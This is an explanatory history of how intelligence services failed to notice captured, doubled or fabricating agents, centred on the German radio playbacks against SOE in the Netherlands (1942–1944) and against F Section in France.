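# How intelligence handlers failed to notice that their agents were captured, doubled or inventing reports

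## What a distant handler has to find out about an agent

Intelligence services learn many of their secrets from agents, people who work secretly for a service without being on its staff. An agent might be a clerk in a foreign ministry, an engineer in a weapons plant, or a radio operator who has parachuted into occupied territory. His handler is the officer who directs him and receives his reports or, more loosely, the service behind that officer. In newspapers, a "CIA agent" is usually an employee of the US Central Intelligence Agency, but the CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* calls employees officers and keeps "agent" for outsiders, typically foreigners who spy on their own countries.

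Many handlers seldom or never meet their agents. During the Second World War, the two sides kept up hundreds of secret radio links with agents, according to *Agent Radio Operation During World War II*, an anonymous article the CIA has declassified. The agents' sets were so weak that base operators struggled to hear them over the noise. Alexander Orleans estimated in CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2025 that a CIA officer in Moscow in the 1980s could hope for four to seven minutes face to face with a source. Moscow was a denied area, a place where the opposing security service makes long meetings and independent checks nearly impossible.

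From a few minutes' talk or a page of decoded Morse, the handler has to work out whether the agent is free, whether he is loyal, and whether what he says is true. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. An agent in a cell may be entirely loyal, and one who is both free and loyal may send false reports because somebody lied to him. A traitor may send accurate reports for a year because his real masters want the handler to believe him later. The handler is also prone to what psychologists call truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants.

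### Four failures that look the same from headquarters

An enemy who captures a radio operator with his set, codes and timetable can have one of his own men send the messages, even if the real agent has told his captors nothing or is dead. Keeping up a captured operator's traffic with his unsuspecting headquarters is called radio playback. German counterintelligence did this to London from the occupied Netherlands between 1942 and 1944. When the enemy impersonates the agent, headquarters can at least judge by the style of the sending. Base operators came to know their agents by the way they formed Morse characters. *Agent Radio Operation During World War II* records that in many cases they could tell when an enemy had taken over.

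That clue disappears if the captors make the agent send the messages himself, because the hand, the phrasing and the memories are then all his own. Such an agent is called "turned", but a man who agrees under threat has seldom changed his allegiance, and he may be looking for a way to warn his handler. Services plan for this with a security check, a deliberate feature of an operator's messages, such as a particular spelling mistake. If it is missing or changed, headquarters should conclude that the enemy has him.

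A dangle is a false volunteer whom a service sends out so that its opponent will recruit him. He is disloyal to his handler from the start, so there is no arrest or change in his behaviour for the handler to notice. He can also use his security check correctly every time.

A fabricator invents his reports, usually for money, asylum or a cause, without direction from an opposing service. One example is the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, whose stories of mobile germ-weapon plants helped the US government argue for invading Iraq in 2003. A fabricator is free to come and go, and he may bear his handler no ill will.

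In all of these cases the reports keep arriving in the expected form, with plausible content. A handler cannot rely on oddities to tell good agents from bad ones either, because genuine agents also do odd things. One wartime operator in northern Italy finished his own transmission and then asked his base, in uncoded text, to take the messages of another agent, "George", whom a different centre had trained. The base asked where George was, and the reply, again uncoded, was that he was on leave. To a suspicious officer this would look much like a capture. As far as the base ever learned, both men stayed free until Allied troops reached them.

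Which failure the handler is facing still matters, because the remedies differ. A security check can expose an impersonator who doesn't know about it and gives a turned agent a chance to warn the handler. It does nothing against a dangle or a fabricator. A spy inside the opposing service might find a file on a dangle, but there will be none on a fabricator.

This is one practical reason for keeping the term "double agent" narrow. In *Observations on the Double Agent*, a then-secret 1962 paper for CIA officers, F. M. Begoum defined a double agent as a person who does clandestine work for two services, gives at least one of them information about the other, and keeps something significant from one on the orders of the other. Begoum allowed that a double agent might not know he is one, but thought this extremely rare. A dangle conceals that the service he offers to betray told him to make the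 offer.

Begoum's scheme excludes fabricators and peddlers of information because they work for themselves and not for a service, so they are not agents at all. By the same logic, a prisoner whose captors impersonate him isn't a double agent, since he isn't doing anything for anyone. The CIA glossary describes a double agent somewhat differently, as someone who starts with one service and then volunteers for, or is recruited by, a second. That fits a turned agent well and a dangle less well. The least confusing definition, which covers both, is an agent who appears to work for one service while another directs what he does and what he tells the first.

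Begoum thought that the way a case began affected the rest of it. Some double agents walk in and offer themselves. Others agree after a service has detected them, and many of these become what the trade called "piston agents", whose attitude changes each time they cross from one side to the other. The exception is the agent whom the first service forced into spying and who is relieved to be found out.

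The subtlest way to begin a double-agent operation is the "stake-out". A service works out which local citizens its opponent would most like to recruit, recruits them itself, and waits for the opponent to approach one. The opponent's officer who eventually does so believes that he chose the agent himself.

### What the opponent gains, and what he pays

A double agent is useful to the service that controls him even if he never passes on a lie. His handler gives him questions to answer, and the questions show what the handler's service doesn't know. His equipment shows what technical support that service has. Over months he learns about its methods, its training and some of its officers, including which ones drink or boast. He collects its money. He also takes up time that its officers could spend looking for a good source.

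Begoum distinguished operational deception, about a service's own abilities and its hold over the agent, from national deception, about a government's intentions. A service can also plant an item in the channel and watch through another source how the opponent reacts. The agent may come to dominate his handler and try to recruit him.

American opinion on whether all this is worth the effort has shifted. John Ehrman, a retired CIA analyst, argued in 2009 that double agents and dangles usually reveal too little about the target service to justify the work. Early in his career, a colleague or superior had told him that the CIA's job was to collect information, not give it away, and he didn't question this for thirty years. Ehrman withdrew his judgement in *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?* (2024), after studying enough cases, many with the CIA as the victim,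 to conclude that a good double or dangle can devastate the service that believes in him.

The old objection was partly right. Handlers drop sources who produce nothing, so a service running a double agent has to give away feed material, which is true or harmless information that makes the agent credible. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* lists it under its slang name, chicken feed. J. C. Masterman, the Oxford historian who helped run Britain's double agents against Germany, wrote that an enemy will accept a lie only if it rests on "a firm foundation of previous truth", a line Kirkus Reviews quoted from his account of the work.

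Choosing material to feed the other side is laborious. It must not go beyond what the agent could plausibly know, and it should not make the other side want more on a subject about which the controlling service can't safely say more. For classified material, Begoum wanted a precise record of each item, its date and the department that had cleared it.

Someone has to approve the release of this information, and in some services nobody wants to. Orleans describes KGB officers of the 1980s who feared that a superior would later decide they had released too much. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of the agency's Soviet sources to the KGB in 1985, said after his arrest that no one in the Soviet military would approve even a worthless document for release to the West. The KGB also worried that a dangle who knew enough to be convincing might really defect.

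Because of this reluctance, the handler can test an agent by asking for information that would hurt the opponent to give up and seeing whether it arrives. It is harder to say how much the result tells him. In 1962 Begoum credited the Soviets with patience and a readiness to sacrifice valuable information to build up an important double agent, which is nearly the reverse of what Orleans reports of the 1980s. Perhaps the practice changed, or perhaps it always varied with the importance of the case. Either way, a rule about what the other side would never give up describes its past habits. Begoum cautioned that a volunteer who hands over secrets that surely no service would sacrifice may be telling the truth, but may still be a provocation.

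A handler who discovers that an opponent controls his agent need not break off contact. The CIA often kept such cases going when the agent had been arrested in a denied area, because continued messages might be keeping him alive. It could also study what the opponent chose to feed it. A service gets these benefits only if it knows that its agent is under enemy control.

### Why the messages matter more than the man

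Control is the power of a service to start, change or stop what an agent does and sends. Begoum added that this power comes from physical or psychological leverage, which the officer either uses or lets the agent know he could use. He thought officers talked a good deal of nonsense about control. Nobody controls an agent as he controls a car. An officer abroad usually has no power of arrest, and a double agent is in regular contact with the other side, which also directs part of his life by giving him tasks. Pressure can backfire, because a frightened double may escape from his position by confessing to the service he is supposed to be deceiving.

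A service rarely has complete physical control of an agent except in wartime, when it can hold a captured agent prisoner. Begoum considered at least partial control of an agent's communications essential, and observed that whoever controls them has considerable control over the agent.

A distant handler has only the agent's messages to judge by. An enemy who held a radio operator's codes, set and transmission timetable could therefore send messages in his name, and headquarters could not tell the difference, whatever had happened to the operator himself. Capturing the operator without finding his codes would not make this possible.

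A well-trained agent who is working under duress can seem to cooperate and then, at a good moment, slip in a signal that he is not free. According to Begoum, a number of captured Soviet, British and German agents did this during the war. A dangle shows his new handler one line of communication with his old service and hides another, perhaps a second system of secret writing. The handler reads everything sent on the first line, which carries only what the old service wants him to read.

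Orleans counts it as a warning sign when an agent insists on making all the decisions about when, how and for how long he and his handler communicate, since the handler then has to wait for the agent and has hardly any leverage over him. The sign is weak on its own, because a genuine source in a hostile capital also has excellent reasons to be fussy about meetings. Orleans accepts that the warning signs in a bad case can appear in a good one too.

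### Six methods of checking, and what distance does to them

Asset validation is the continuing work of testing whether a source is who he says he is, has the access he claims and is free of hostile control. Orleans lists six traditional methods:

- Corroboration: compare the agent's reports with what other sources say.
- Test tasks: set him a job or a question because the answer will show whether he is genuine (an operational test).
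- Intelligence about the agent: collect facts on his past, his work and his private life.
- Polygraph: question him while a machine records his breathing, pulse and sweating.
- Penetration of the opposing service: recruit someone there who can find out whether it is running him.
- Surveillance: watch where he goes and whom he meets.

A distant handler cannot polygraph an agent, because the agent has to be in the room, and cannot have the agent watched where the opponent's police control the streets. The only intelligence about the agent is what is already on file and what an occasional defector knows.

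A handler can still set test tasks from a distance, but they are less effective. He can send a question by radio or in a hidden envelope, but whoever controls the agent's communications also receives it and has days to compose a reply. If the answer is vague, the handler can only send another message, without the chance to press the agent or watch his face as he could in a long conversation.

A handler can corroborate an agent's reports without meeting him, but this takes a second source, and handlers often recruit an agent in a denied area because they have no other source there. The second source must also be independent of the first, which is hard to establish if the same opponent could be behind both. Penetrating the opposing service is the method least affected by distance from the agent, but it is also the hardest to arrange, because a service that can barely meet one source in a hostile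 capital will struggle to place another inside that capital's security police.

Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence chief whom Orleans quotes, drew up a shorter list for denied areas. A service can use a source inside the opposition if it has one. Otherwise it must rely on the value of the agent's intelligence, any corroboration, and the circumstances of the case, above all how it started. Value calls for the most caution, because the opponent can supply feed material to make an agent's reports valuable. Orleans warns against treating an agent's production alone as solid evidence that the agent is genuine. He is also more pessimistic than Redmond, and sees an impediment to every one of the six methods in a denied area that the opponent controls.

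Passing a test suggests at most that an agent was free when he took it. If the police arrest him afterwards, his messages can still arrive on time and in the right cipher. Begoum told officers to use the polygraph early, repeat it later and treat testing as continuous.

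## Checking that a radio operator is free: the Netherlands, 1942 to 1944

The police can arrest a radio operator at any time, so he has to show in every message that he is still free. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which the British government set up in 1940 to organise sabotage and resistance in occupied countries, could look for evidence of this in his cipher, his touch on the Morse key and his security check.

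The cipher was a double transposition. The operator wrote his text in rows under a key phrase, copied the letters off column by column in an order that the phrase determined, and then repeated the process on the result. This changed only the positions of the letters, so German codebreakers still had normal letter frequencies to work with. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, an online history of the Dutch case, the system was fairly easy to break. Even a correctly enciphered message showed only that the sender knew the key. The Germans caught one Dutch operator with the poem containing his key in his pocket, and they found another's code hidden in the bottom of a matchbox.

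SOE began to record each agent's style of sending Morse only in 1943. Nerves and bad reception altered that style, and a skilled operator could imitate it.

The remaining method was the security check. The Foreign Office explained SOE's version in a 1949 letter to the British ambassador in The Hague, which *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) prints in Dutch. Each agent had a true check and a bluff check, and had to use one of them in every message. If the enemy caught him, he could reveal the bluff check, which would then appear in everything he sent, but he was never to reveal the true one.

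Suppose an operator's true check is to replace every tenth letter of his text with the next letter of the alphabet, and his bluff check is to end with an X. He wants to report that he needs two sets and more money. If he is free, he enciphers this:

NEED TWO SEUS AND MORE MPNEY STOP ALM WELL

If he is a prisoner and has told his captors about the X, he enciphers this:

NEED TWO SETS AND MORE MONEY STOP ALL WELL X

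A clerk in London who counts to the tenth, twentieth and thirtieth letters can tell the two versions apart at once. A clerk who reads for meaning will mistake the errors in the first version for carelessness and may even correct them, which removes the check.

The captor can discover the true check in several ways. He can beat it out of the prisoner. If he has the cipher and has recorded earlier messages, he can decipher them and see that none ends in X and that the mistakes fall ten letters apart. Two or three messages would probably be enough. He can also send a message without the check and wait for headquarters to complain.

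### The arrest of Lauwers

Two Germans ran the work against British agents in the Netherlands. Hermann Giskes headed counterespionage there for the Abwehr, the military intelligence service. Joseph Schreieder did the same job for the security police, who, unlike the Abwehr, had the power to arrest and interrogate civilians.

The Germans had already tried radio playback on MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. In August 1941 they caught an MI6 operator who had kept old messages beside his set, in cipher and in clear. In February 1942 they caught another, Willem van der Reyden, who thought someone had betrayed him and explained to them the cipher system, which SOE had taken over from MI6. He sent a message on their orders but left out his true check. MI6 noticed the omission and broke off contact, only weeks before SOE's first failure.

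SOE's operator Huub Lauwers had parachuted into the eastern Netherlands in November 1941 with a saboteur, Thijs Taconis. They wore identical clothes and carried silver coins that were no longer valid. Lauwers's set didn't work properly until a student found a faulty switch, and he first made radio contact with London on 3 January 1942.

By then an informer, George Ridderhof, was reporting on the two agents. He had offered himself to the Abwehr in the summer of 1941 and, partly by using feed material from Giskes, had won the trust of a Dutch reserve captain who was helping them. *De kettingreactie in het Englandspiel* (Van Rietschoten, 2011) dates Ridderhof's first report on the pair to 10 December 1941. Giskes didn't believe it. He wrote on it that Ridderhof could go to the North Pole with his story, and later named the operation *Nordpol*, though it is better known as the *Englandspiel*,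 or England game. Ridderhof later offered the agents a lorry for their first delivery of weapons.

German police arrested Lauwers in The Hague on 6 March 1942 and Taconis three days later. Lauwers was carrying three enciphered messages that he hadn't yet sent. SOE had told him that after capture he could work for the enemy as long as he left out his true check, which was a mistake at every sixteenth letter. He agreed to transmit once Giskes had promised to save Taconis from execution. In mid-March he sent the three old messages, which still contained the true check. He told the Germans that his check was to write "stip" or "step" for "stop". On 19 March he sent the first message Giskes had written for him, which contained only this false check.

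MI6 staff, who still handled SOE's radio traffic, noticed that the check was missing and told SOE. Lauwers had sent 17 messages while he was free, and according to TracesOfWar the check was right in every one. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, put its absence down to poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference.

The content of the messages also reassured SOE. According to Van Rietschoten, who follows the Dutch historian Loe de Jong, SOE reasoned that the intelligence Lauwers sent could not have come from the Germans and that the weapons delivery had apparently succeeded. Neither was evidence that Lauwers was free, because Giskes wrote the messages and Ridderhof had been at the delivery.

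Blizard postponed sending the next agent, Nol Baatsen, and then sent him anyway. Baatsen parachuted in on the night of 27 March, and Ridderhof was waiting for him with the password. Two Dutch policemen who worked for Schreieder arrested him. The Germans told Baatsen that London had betrayed him, and the shock made him talk at length.

Lauwers then refused to continue. He resumed after Giskes promised that the prisoners would live, and also because he had begun to think that London had understood him. The postponement seemed to support this, as did the next delivery of supplies, which contained no transmitter. He thought the British might be running a deception of their own. He used the false check for seven months.

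### From one channel to about eighteen

SOE made it much easier for the arrests to spread by using one channel to put agents in touch with another. On 27 April, London sent a message to Lauwers's set telling Taconis to go to a cigar shop in Haarlem and use a code phrase to ask for a man. One of Schreieder's policemen went in his place. The next day the police had two more agents, who knew of a meeting in a Utrecht hotel on 1 May. The police caught two others there, and a telephone number in a notebook led them to the operator Han Jordaan.

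Jordaan would not give up his true check, so a German operator sent the first message on his channel without it. The missing check was the agreed warning of capture, but London answered that the new operator needed instruction in using the security check. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998), a newspaper report on newly released SOE files, gives the reply as "You ought to use your security checks". Jordaan then saw little point in withholding the check, because London itself had asked for it.

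From May 1942 London used the captured channels to announce new arrivals and ask for reception committees to mark the landing grounds with lights, and the Germans provided the committees. The first pair to land brought a set and codes for an agent already in prison, which gave the Germans a third channel. SOE then ordered the pair to recruit a local operator and parachuted in a set for him. A German police operator took the role. Nobody in London had heard the supposed Dutch recruit transmit before, so nobody could tell from his touch on the key that he was an impostor.

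George Jambroes arrived in June to lead the "Plan for Holland", which called for a secret army of 1,070 saboteurs in 17 districts. He carried the plan uncoded, so Giskes learned what progress London hoped to hear about and could report it. In July another operator, Gerard van Hemert, left out his security check. Staff in London noted on his telegrams that the check was missing, but stayed in contact.

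The arrests were usually quiet. The new arrivals took the policemen for resistance men and chatted with them. When the agents took off their jump suits, the policemen handcuffed them. Schreieder then questioned each agent as though he already knew everything, down to the colour of a classroom wall at the training school. Most agents saw no point in holding back, and whatever they added helped him persuade the next one.

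By the end of October 1942 the Germans had 12 radio channels. The number later rose to about 18, and the evidence doesn't allow a more exact figure. Lashmar and Staerck count 18 by April 1943, but van Rietschoten reaches 18 only with an operator who landed in late May. His count includes an MI6 agent's set, which, according to TracesOfWar, MI6 cut off after the first message because the security check was missing.

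Giskes still had to explain to SOE why its agents carried out so little sabotage. When SOE ordered Taconis's group to blow up the radio masts at Kootwijk, which the German navy used to communicate with its submarines, Giskes staged an attack with blank ammunition and reported that the saboteurs had run into a minefield. The Dutch newspapers carried the story, and SOE told Taconis, who was a prisoner, that he had won a decoration. When SOE ordered the destruction of canal locks, Giskes stopped transmitting on the channel, as if the agents had fled or the police had caught them.

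The Germans found SOE's requests for agents to come home harder to deal with, because they could not fake an agent's arrival in England by radio. When London asked for Jambroes, they reported that he had died in a gunfight. When it asked for an invented saboteur called Fred, they said he was under arrest in Paris. They then claimed that Jambroes's successor had died in France. Colonel Mattheus de Bruyne, who supplied SOE with Dutch recruits, refused at the end of May 1943 to provide any more, partly because none of the men had returned. That same month, somebody at SOE wrote a memorandum describing a complete sabotage organisation of 62 cells and some 420 men, ready for action.

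### The warnings that Lauwers and Marks described

Lauwers said after the war that he had done more than leave out his check. When he changed frequency, he sent the letters "ght" instead of the normal code group, and he replaced the signal for "no more messages" with "cau". Later he sent "caught" in full and then marked it as an error. He also claimed to have hidden the words "worked with Jerry" among the random letters at the beginning and end of each message.

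De Jong thought it quite possible that London had missed all this. Young operators wrote down the groups, and other people deciphered them. The decipherers wanted the text of the message and did not look at frequency signals or filler, and the copies that reached the Dutch section left the filler out.

Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes section, gave a different kind of warning. Agents in hiding made mistakes when they enciphered, so London regularly received indecipherable messages from other countries. Marks says he noticed that none came from the Netherlands. He concluded that German specialists were doing the enciphering, at a desk and with time to check their work.

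Marks then set a trap, which The Spectator (1998) described in a review of his memoir, *Between Silk and Cyanide*. He sent the Netherlands a muddled message that only an expert cryptographer could have deciphered. He expected a genuine agent to ask London to repeat it, but nobody did. Alan Malcher's *Leo Marks head of SOE Codes and Cyphers* quotes him as saying that there was "no other conceivable explanation" than capture, but his superiors were not convinced. An agent who had missed the transmission, or given up on it, wouldn't have asked for a repeat either. A reply showing that somebody had read the message would have been much better evidence of capture.

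Marks also told a story about a London operator who ended a transmission with HH and immediately got HH back. German operators habitually signed off with these letters, short for *Heil Hitler*.

Nearly all of this rests on Marks's own account. The Los Angeles Times' *British Code Master of WWII Is Haunted by Successes, Failures* reports that he was 78 when his memoir was about to appear, more than half a century after the events. MI6 took over SOE's archive in 1946 and burned the telegrams, so nobody can count the undecipherable ones or check them for Lauwers's "caught".

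The other records only partly fit his account. The Foreign Office wrote in 1949 that many messages from the Netherlands had arrived garbled, which seems to contradict him but may not. In a transposition cipher, a misheard letter makes only one letter of the decoded text wrong, whereas a skipped letter or a misnumbered column can scramble the whole message. Bad reception could therefore have hidden some security checks in traffic that London could always read.

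SOE's own inquiry is harder to reconcile with the trap. Lashmar and Staerck quote it as finding that serious doubts arose as early as July 1942, that the section's chief ignored them, and that there was a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions". Marks says that he did test his suspicions but that a superior ordered him not to discuss his findings, which could explain why the people running the inquiry didn't know about the test.

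### The escape and the closing message

By mid-1943 there was also evidence from outside the radio traffic. The Royal Air Force was losing more than 10% of its aircraft on these flights, compared with a normal 1 to 3%, and the Air Ministry raised the alarm in early June. On 23 June London received a telegram reporting that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists. The report came from Pieter Dourlein, an imprisoned agent who had got word out through a chain of helpers. Becker and Becker recount that SOE's investigation mainly cast doubt on the source in the Netherlands.

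Dourlein and another agent, Ben Ubbink, escaped from the prison at Haaren on the night of 29 August 1943. Giskes immediately told London that the Gestapo had turned both men and that they were on their way to England as German spies. Because SOE trusted the channel he used, he could discredit the two men.

Dourlein and Ubbink reached Switzerland in November and reported that the whole organisation was in German hands. SOE investigated again, this time with MI6 and the domestic security service, MI5, and established that something was badly wrong. When the two men arrived in London on 1 February 1944, their interrogators suspected that the Germans had sent them. The British held them in Brixton prison from late May to mid-June.

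Giskes realised that the British knew their operators had been captured when London's messages became emptier and papers taken from a captured agent pointed the same way. On 1 April 1944 he closed the operation with a message in plain English to "Messrs Blunt, Bingham and Successors Ltd". Blunt was Blizard's code name, and Seymour Bingham had succeeded him in September 1942. Giskes complained that the British were trying to do business in the Netherlands without the Germans as their "sole agent", and promised future visitors "the same care and result" as earlier agents had received.

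How many agents SOE lost depends on who is counting:

- Becker and Becker give 51 SOE agents who fell into German hands.
- Lashmar and Staerck, from the SOE files, give 56 sent up to October 1943. German reception parties met 43 of them. Eight of the 56 survived, and the Germans executed 36 at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944.
- TracesOfWar gives 56 prisoners at Haaren in August 1943, of whom 48 belonged to SOE and eight to MI6. It also reports the loss of 12 aircraft and 83 airmen, and repeats de Jong's total of 130 dead.

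Some lists include MI6 agents or men who were only loosely involved. Van Rietschoten compared one list of 73 names with another of 61.

### Blunder, treason or sacrifice

A Dutch parliamentary inquiry led by Leendert Donker heard more than two hundred Dutch witnesses on the wartime secret services and reported in 1950. It found serious mistakes but no treason. The British Foreign Office called the mistakes "errors of judgement".

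The British defended those errors by saying that reception was poor, that many agents forgot or misunderstood their instructions, and that SOE's experience elsewhere had shown a missing check to be far from conclusive. The last point has some force, and how much a missing check should count is a question of probabilities. But the defence is weak in this case. Lauwers told the inquiry that SOE's instructors had stressed the check as the way to signal that an agent wasn't free, and he had used it correctly 17 times. MI6 had the same bad weather and still acted on missing checks. SOE did look into individual omissions, but it never examined an operator's checks over a longer period, which would have made a change after arrest easier to see.

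The Foreign Office also conceded in its letter that officers who run secret operations resist the idea that the enemy has their agent, and may go on believing in him against all the evidence. Hugh van der Mandele, a Dutch economist who has written on the affair, suggests that psychologists would replace "stupidity" with "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to a preferred line of thought. He adds that the Dutch section was not the only one to ignore such signs, and SOE's French section was another example. According to the summary in Judd's *Mission not accomplished* (2002), M. R. D. Foot, who had full access to the surviving official papers when writing *SOE in the Low Countries*, also blamed poor training, ignorance of Dutch conditions and growing pressure for results.

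The accusation of treason began with Schreieder, who told prisoners during interrogation that there was a traitor in London and named Bingham. He knew so much that the claim was believable, and Dourlein and Ubbink brought it back with them. After the war Schreieder said it had been a trick to break the agents. Earlier prisoners and captured papers can explain what he knew, and Bingham wasn't yet working for the Dutch section when the operation began.

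Donker's verdict on this point deserves only moderate weight, because the British controlled what he learned. The Foreign Office kept away witnesses whom MI6 thought unreliable, had an official present when the others gave evidence, and told them they could withhold information. The Foreign Office's internal correspondence is more persuasive, because its officials were asking one another what had happened. One of them, Ivo Mallet, listed the possible explanations as treason, a deliberate plan to destroy the agents, their sacrifice to build up Schreieder as a double agent, and a failure at SOE through stupidity, laziness or carelessness. He found no evidence of treason and called the failure at SOE the least unlikely explanation. However, MI6 could have kept a secret from Mallet as well.

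The sacrifice theory depends on that possibility. Its fullest version is *Dossier Nordpol*, a 2003 doctoral thesis by the jurist Jo Wolters. He argued that MI6 and the Twenty Committee, which supervised Britain's double agents, knew of Lauwers's arrest and decided to exploit it without telling SOE's Dutch section. Their aim would have been to hold German troops in the west and to suggest an Allied landing near Calais. For Wolters, this explains a series of otherwise baffling British decisions, such as dropping men for more than a year to operators who had left out their checks. Lauwers always believed that London had sacrificed the agents.

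Becker and Becker reply that no established fact supports Wolters's conclusions and that he ignores contrary evidence. The dates also count against his conclusions, since the Allies chose their invasion site only in 1943, a year after the drops began. The Germans kept a large garrison in the Netherlands largely to rest troops from the eastern front, and nobody has shown that they enlarged it because of the Englandspiel.

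MI6's conduct also counts against the theory. Its staff told SOE in March 1942 that Lauwers's check was missing, and in June 1943 MI6 passed on the report of the eight arrested parachutists, which reached SOE through the Dutch services. A service that wanted to keep the Dutch section uninformed is unlikely to have done either. Foot rejected the theory outright. Pieter Hans Hoets, who had written a book in its favour, withdrew his claim in 2006 after talking to Foot. Hoets said that, as a lawyer, he had to admit he had no solid evidence.

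## Acting on a missing security check: SOE in France, 1943 to 1944

SOE's Dutch section had been overlooking missing security checks for fifteen months when its French counterpart, F Section, received the same warning. F Section, which Maurice Buckmaster ran from Baker Street in London, sent agents into France to arm and train resistance groups. Its most important network was called Prosper, after the field name of its leader, Francis Suttill. By mid-1943 his contacts stretched from Nantes, near the Atlantic, to the Belgian border. In the official history, *SOE in France*, Foot (1966) blames the network's fall on its members' carelessness.

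### How Prosper fell

SOE taught its agents to keep apart unless their work brought them together. But Suttill, his radio operator Gilbert Norman and his courier Andrée Borrel were almost inseparable, and a second operator, Jack Agazarian, joined them most evenings for cards. Agazarian had orders to deal only with his own network, but when he went home in June 1943, he said he had transmitted for 24 agents.

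In May two men who worked for Giskes in the Netherlands came to Paris, posing as Dutch agents who needed a route to England. They asked for "Gilbert" and found Norman playing poker in a café, where nobody asked them for a password. Three weeks later, in another café, the Germans pretended to arrest one of them, which convinced Suttill's circle that the other was genuine.

The collapse began on 21 June, when German troops stopped a car in a village south of Orléans. In it were two Canadians, Frank Pickersgill and his radio operator Macalister, who had parachuted in to start a network in the east. The troops found a parcel containing new crystals for Norman's radio and messages in plain English from London to other agents. The Germans had been watching Prosper for some time. They then arrested Norman and Borrel soon after midnight on 24 June, and Suttill later that morning.

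Officers of the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, questioned the prisoners at 84 Avenue Foch in Paris. Somebody agreed that the network would give up its hidden weapons in return for a German promise to execute only its leaders, which the Germans did not keep. Foot thinks it was Norman who agreed, and finds no direct evidence that Suttill did. Norman did go round with the Germans collecting equipment, but much of the case against him comes from his captors, and he did not live to answer it. Foot conservatively estimates that 400 arrests followed.

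### London's reply to Norman

Norman's set resumed transmitting on 29 June after some days of silence. Staff at the receiving station in Britain thought the sending could easily be that of "a flustered man doing his first transmission under protest". The message contained his bluff check but not his true one. Several agents had already told London of his arrest, but London only pointed out the omission and told him to be more careful next time.

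The original messages are lost, but Foot sees no reason to doubt the story. Accounts differ on the details. *Gilbert Norman's war*, published by the English accountants' institute (ICAEW), describes the check as two agreed words at the front of the message and leaves open whether Norman or a German sent it. Buckmaster was responsible for the reply, but a signals officer who thought it routine may have written it.

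The Germans learned from the reply that London still trusted the set and that their prisoner had held back a second check, which they could now force out of him. Maurice Southgate, an F Section organiser who met several of the captured operators in prison, reported that London sent such reminders "time after time", and that it congratulated the men when both checks appeared after torture.

The reply also weakened Norman's reason for holding out, and Josef Goetz, the SD's radio specialist, said it finally brought Norman to cooperate. The interrogators, like Schreieder, were telling prisoners that there was a traitor in London, and a reprimand in answer to a distress signal must have made that easier to believe. London could have avoided this by sending an ordinary reply that didn't mention the check.

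Buckmaster and his colleague Penelope Torr decided that Norman was not the type to work under duress. France Antelme, an agent who had just returned from Paris, was sure that Norman would have shot himself first. They trusted their opinion of his character over the signal that SOE had given him for this situation.

In late July Agazarian returned to Paris with Nicolas Bodington, a senior F Section officer, to find out what had happened. London radioed Norman's set for an address where they could meet him. According to Bodington, both men distrusted the answer and tossed a coin to decide who should go. Agazarian lost, and the Germans arrested him at the door. But Coldspur's *The Fall of PROSPER*, a blogger's study of the affair, quotes a later letter in which Suttill's son says that Bodington knew it was a trap and ordered Agazarian to go.

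A careful reading of the texts exposed the playback. F Section showed them to Antelme, and by 7 August he had changed his mind. The sender had evaded the question "Where is Prosper?", dwelt on trivial ones, and never mentioned a friend whom Norman had seen almost daily. The SD had recorded Norman's earlier traffic but lacked the staff to decipher much of it, so Goetz didn't know enough about the network to write convincingly.

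### The radio section in the Avenue Foch

Goetz ran four playbacks against F Section. German direction-finding teams, which searched for secret transmitters, listened to an operator for weeks and learned his touch on the key. After the police caught the operator, one of Goetz's men could imitate his touch. The Germans got the codes and security checks from captured papers or from prisoners. A captured organiser, John Starr, corrected Goetz's spelling and showed him how to set out a technical message.

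| Network and operator | Set captured | What London sent | How the playback came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosper, Norman | June 1943 | Agazarian, to a false address | Antelme read the messages, August 1943 |
| Archdeacon, Macalister | June 1943 | 15 large drops of stores, six parachutists | New arrivals failed to send agreed signals; voice test, May 1944 |
| Butler, Marcel Rousset | September 1943 | 12 drops of stores, four parachutists | Doubts from the turn of the year; the Germans announced it on D-Day |
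| Phono, Noor Inayat Khan | October 1943 | Stores, money, seven parachutists | A new operator's wrong checks, April 1944 |

The 17 parachutists landed between 7 February and 7 March 1944, and the Germans executed all of them. London also sent these networks about 8.6 million francs, then worth some £43,000.

Archdeacon was the easiest to fake because Macalister had never transmitted from France, so London had no earlier messages to compare with the forgeries. The Germans also had his correct checks, presumably because he had written them down. Joseph Placke of the SD toured the area posing as Pickersgill and organised real French resisters to receive the drops. They didn't know that Germans were driving the lorries that took the weapons away. One F Section officer later explained that the staff had believed in the network "because it did in fact exist".

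Rousset tried to trick his captors into making a mistake that London would notice. He told them that he sent his organiser's messages in English and those of two other men in French, when he did the opposite. The organiser's next message arrived in English. According to Starr, London only asked why he had changed language.

Noor Inayat Khan, who had grown up largely in France, arrived there in June 1943 as radio operator for Phono, one of the Prosper network's offshoots. By autumn she was the only F Section operator still free near Paris. She refused a flight home until London could assure her of a replacement. In October somebody sold her address to the Germans for 100,000 francs.

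They found an exercise book in her bedside table containing every message she had sent or received, in cipher and in clear. Her orders were to be "extremely careful with the filing of your messages", and Foot suspects she took this as an instruction to keep them. The book gave Goetz her checks, her phrasing and her past dealings with London, information he had lacked with Norman.

### Which tests worked

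London doubted Khan's messages at first because the tone seemed wrong. For two months it assumed the Germans were probably holding her. Around Christmas it asked trick questions about her family, and it received the correct answers after some delay.

By then Khan was in a German prison, and her captors agreed that she had told them nothing useful. Foot guesses that she had chatted about her family, without thinking it mattered, to a friendly interrogator or to a fellow prisoner whom the Germans had set to draw her out. A correct answer therefore showed only that the sender had information from Khan. SOE should also have treated the delay as a possible warning, since she could have answered at once.

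F Section consulted Antelme again, and he thought that on balance Khan was free. As a test, it then sent one of the twelve containers Goetz had asked for, and he concluded that London had seen through him. He changed his mind when the next drop brought half a million francs. London learned little from these drops, because Germans could collect a container as easily as Khan's friends could, but they showed Goetz how far London trusted him.

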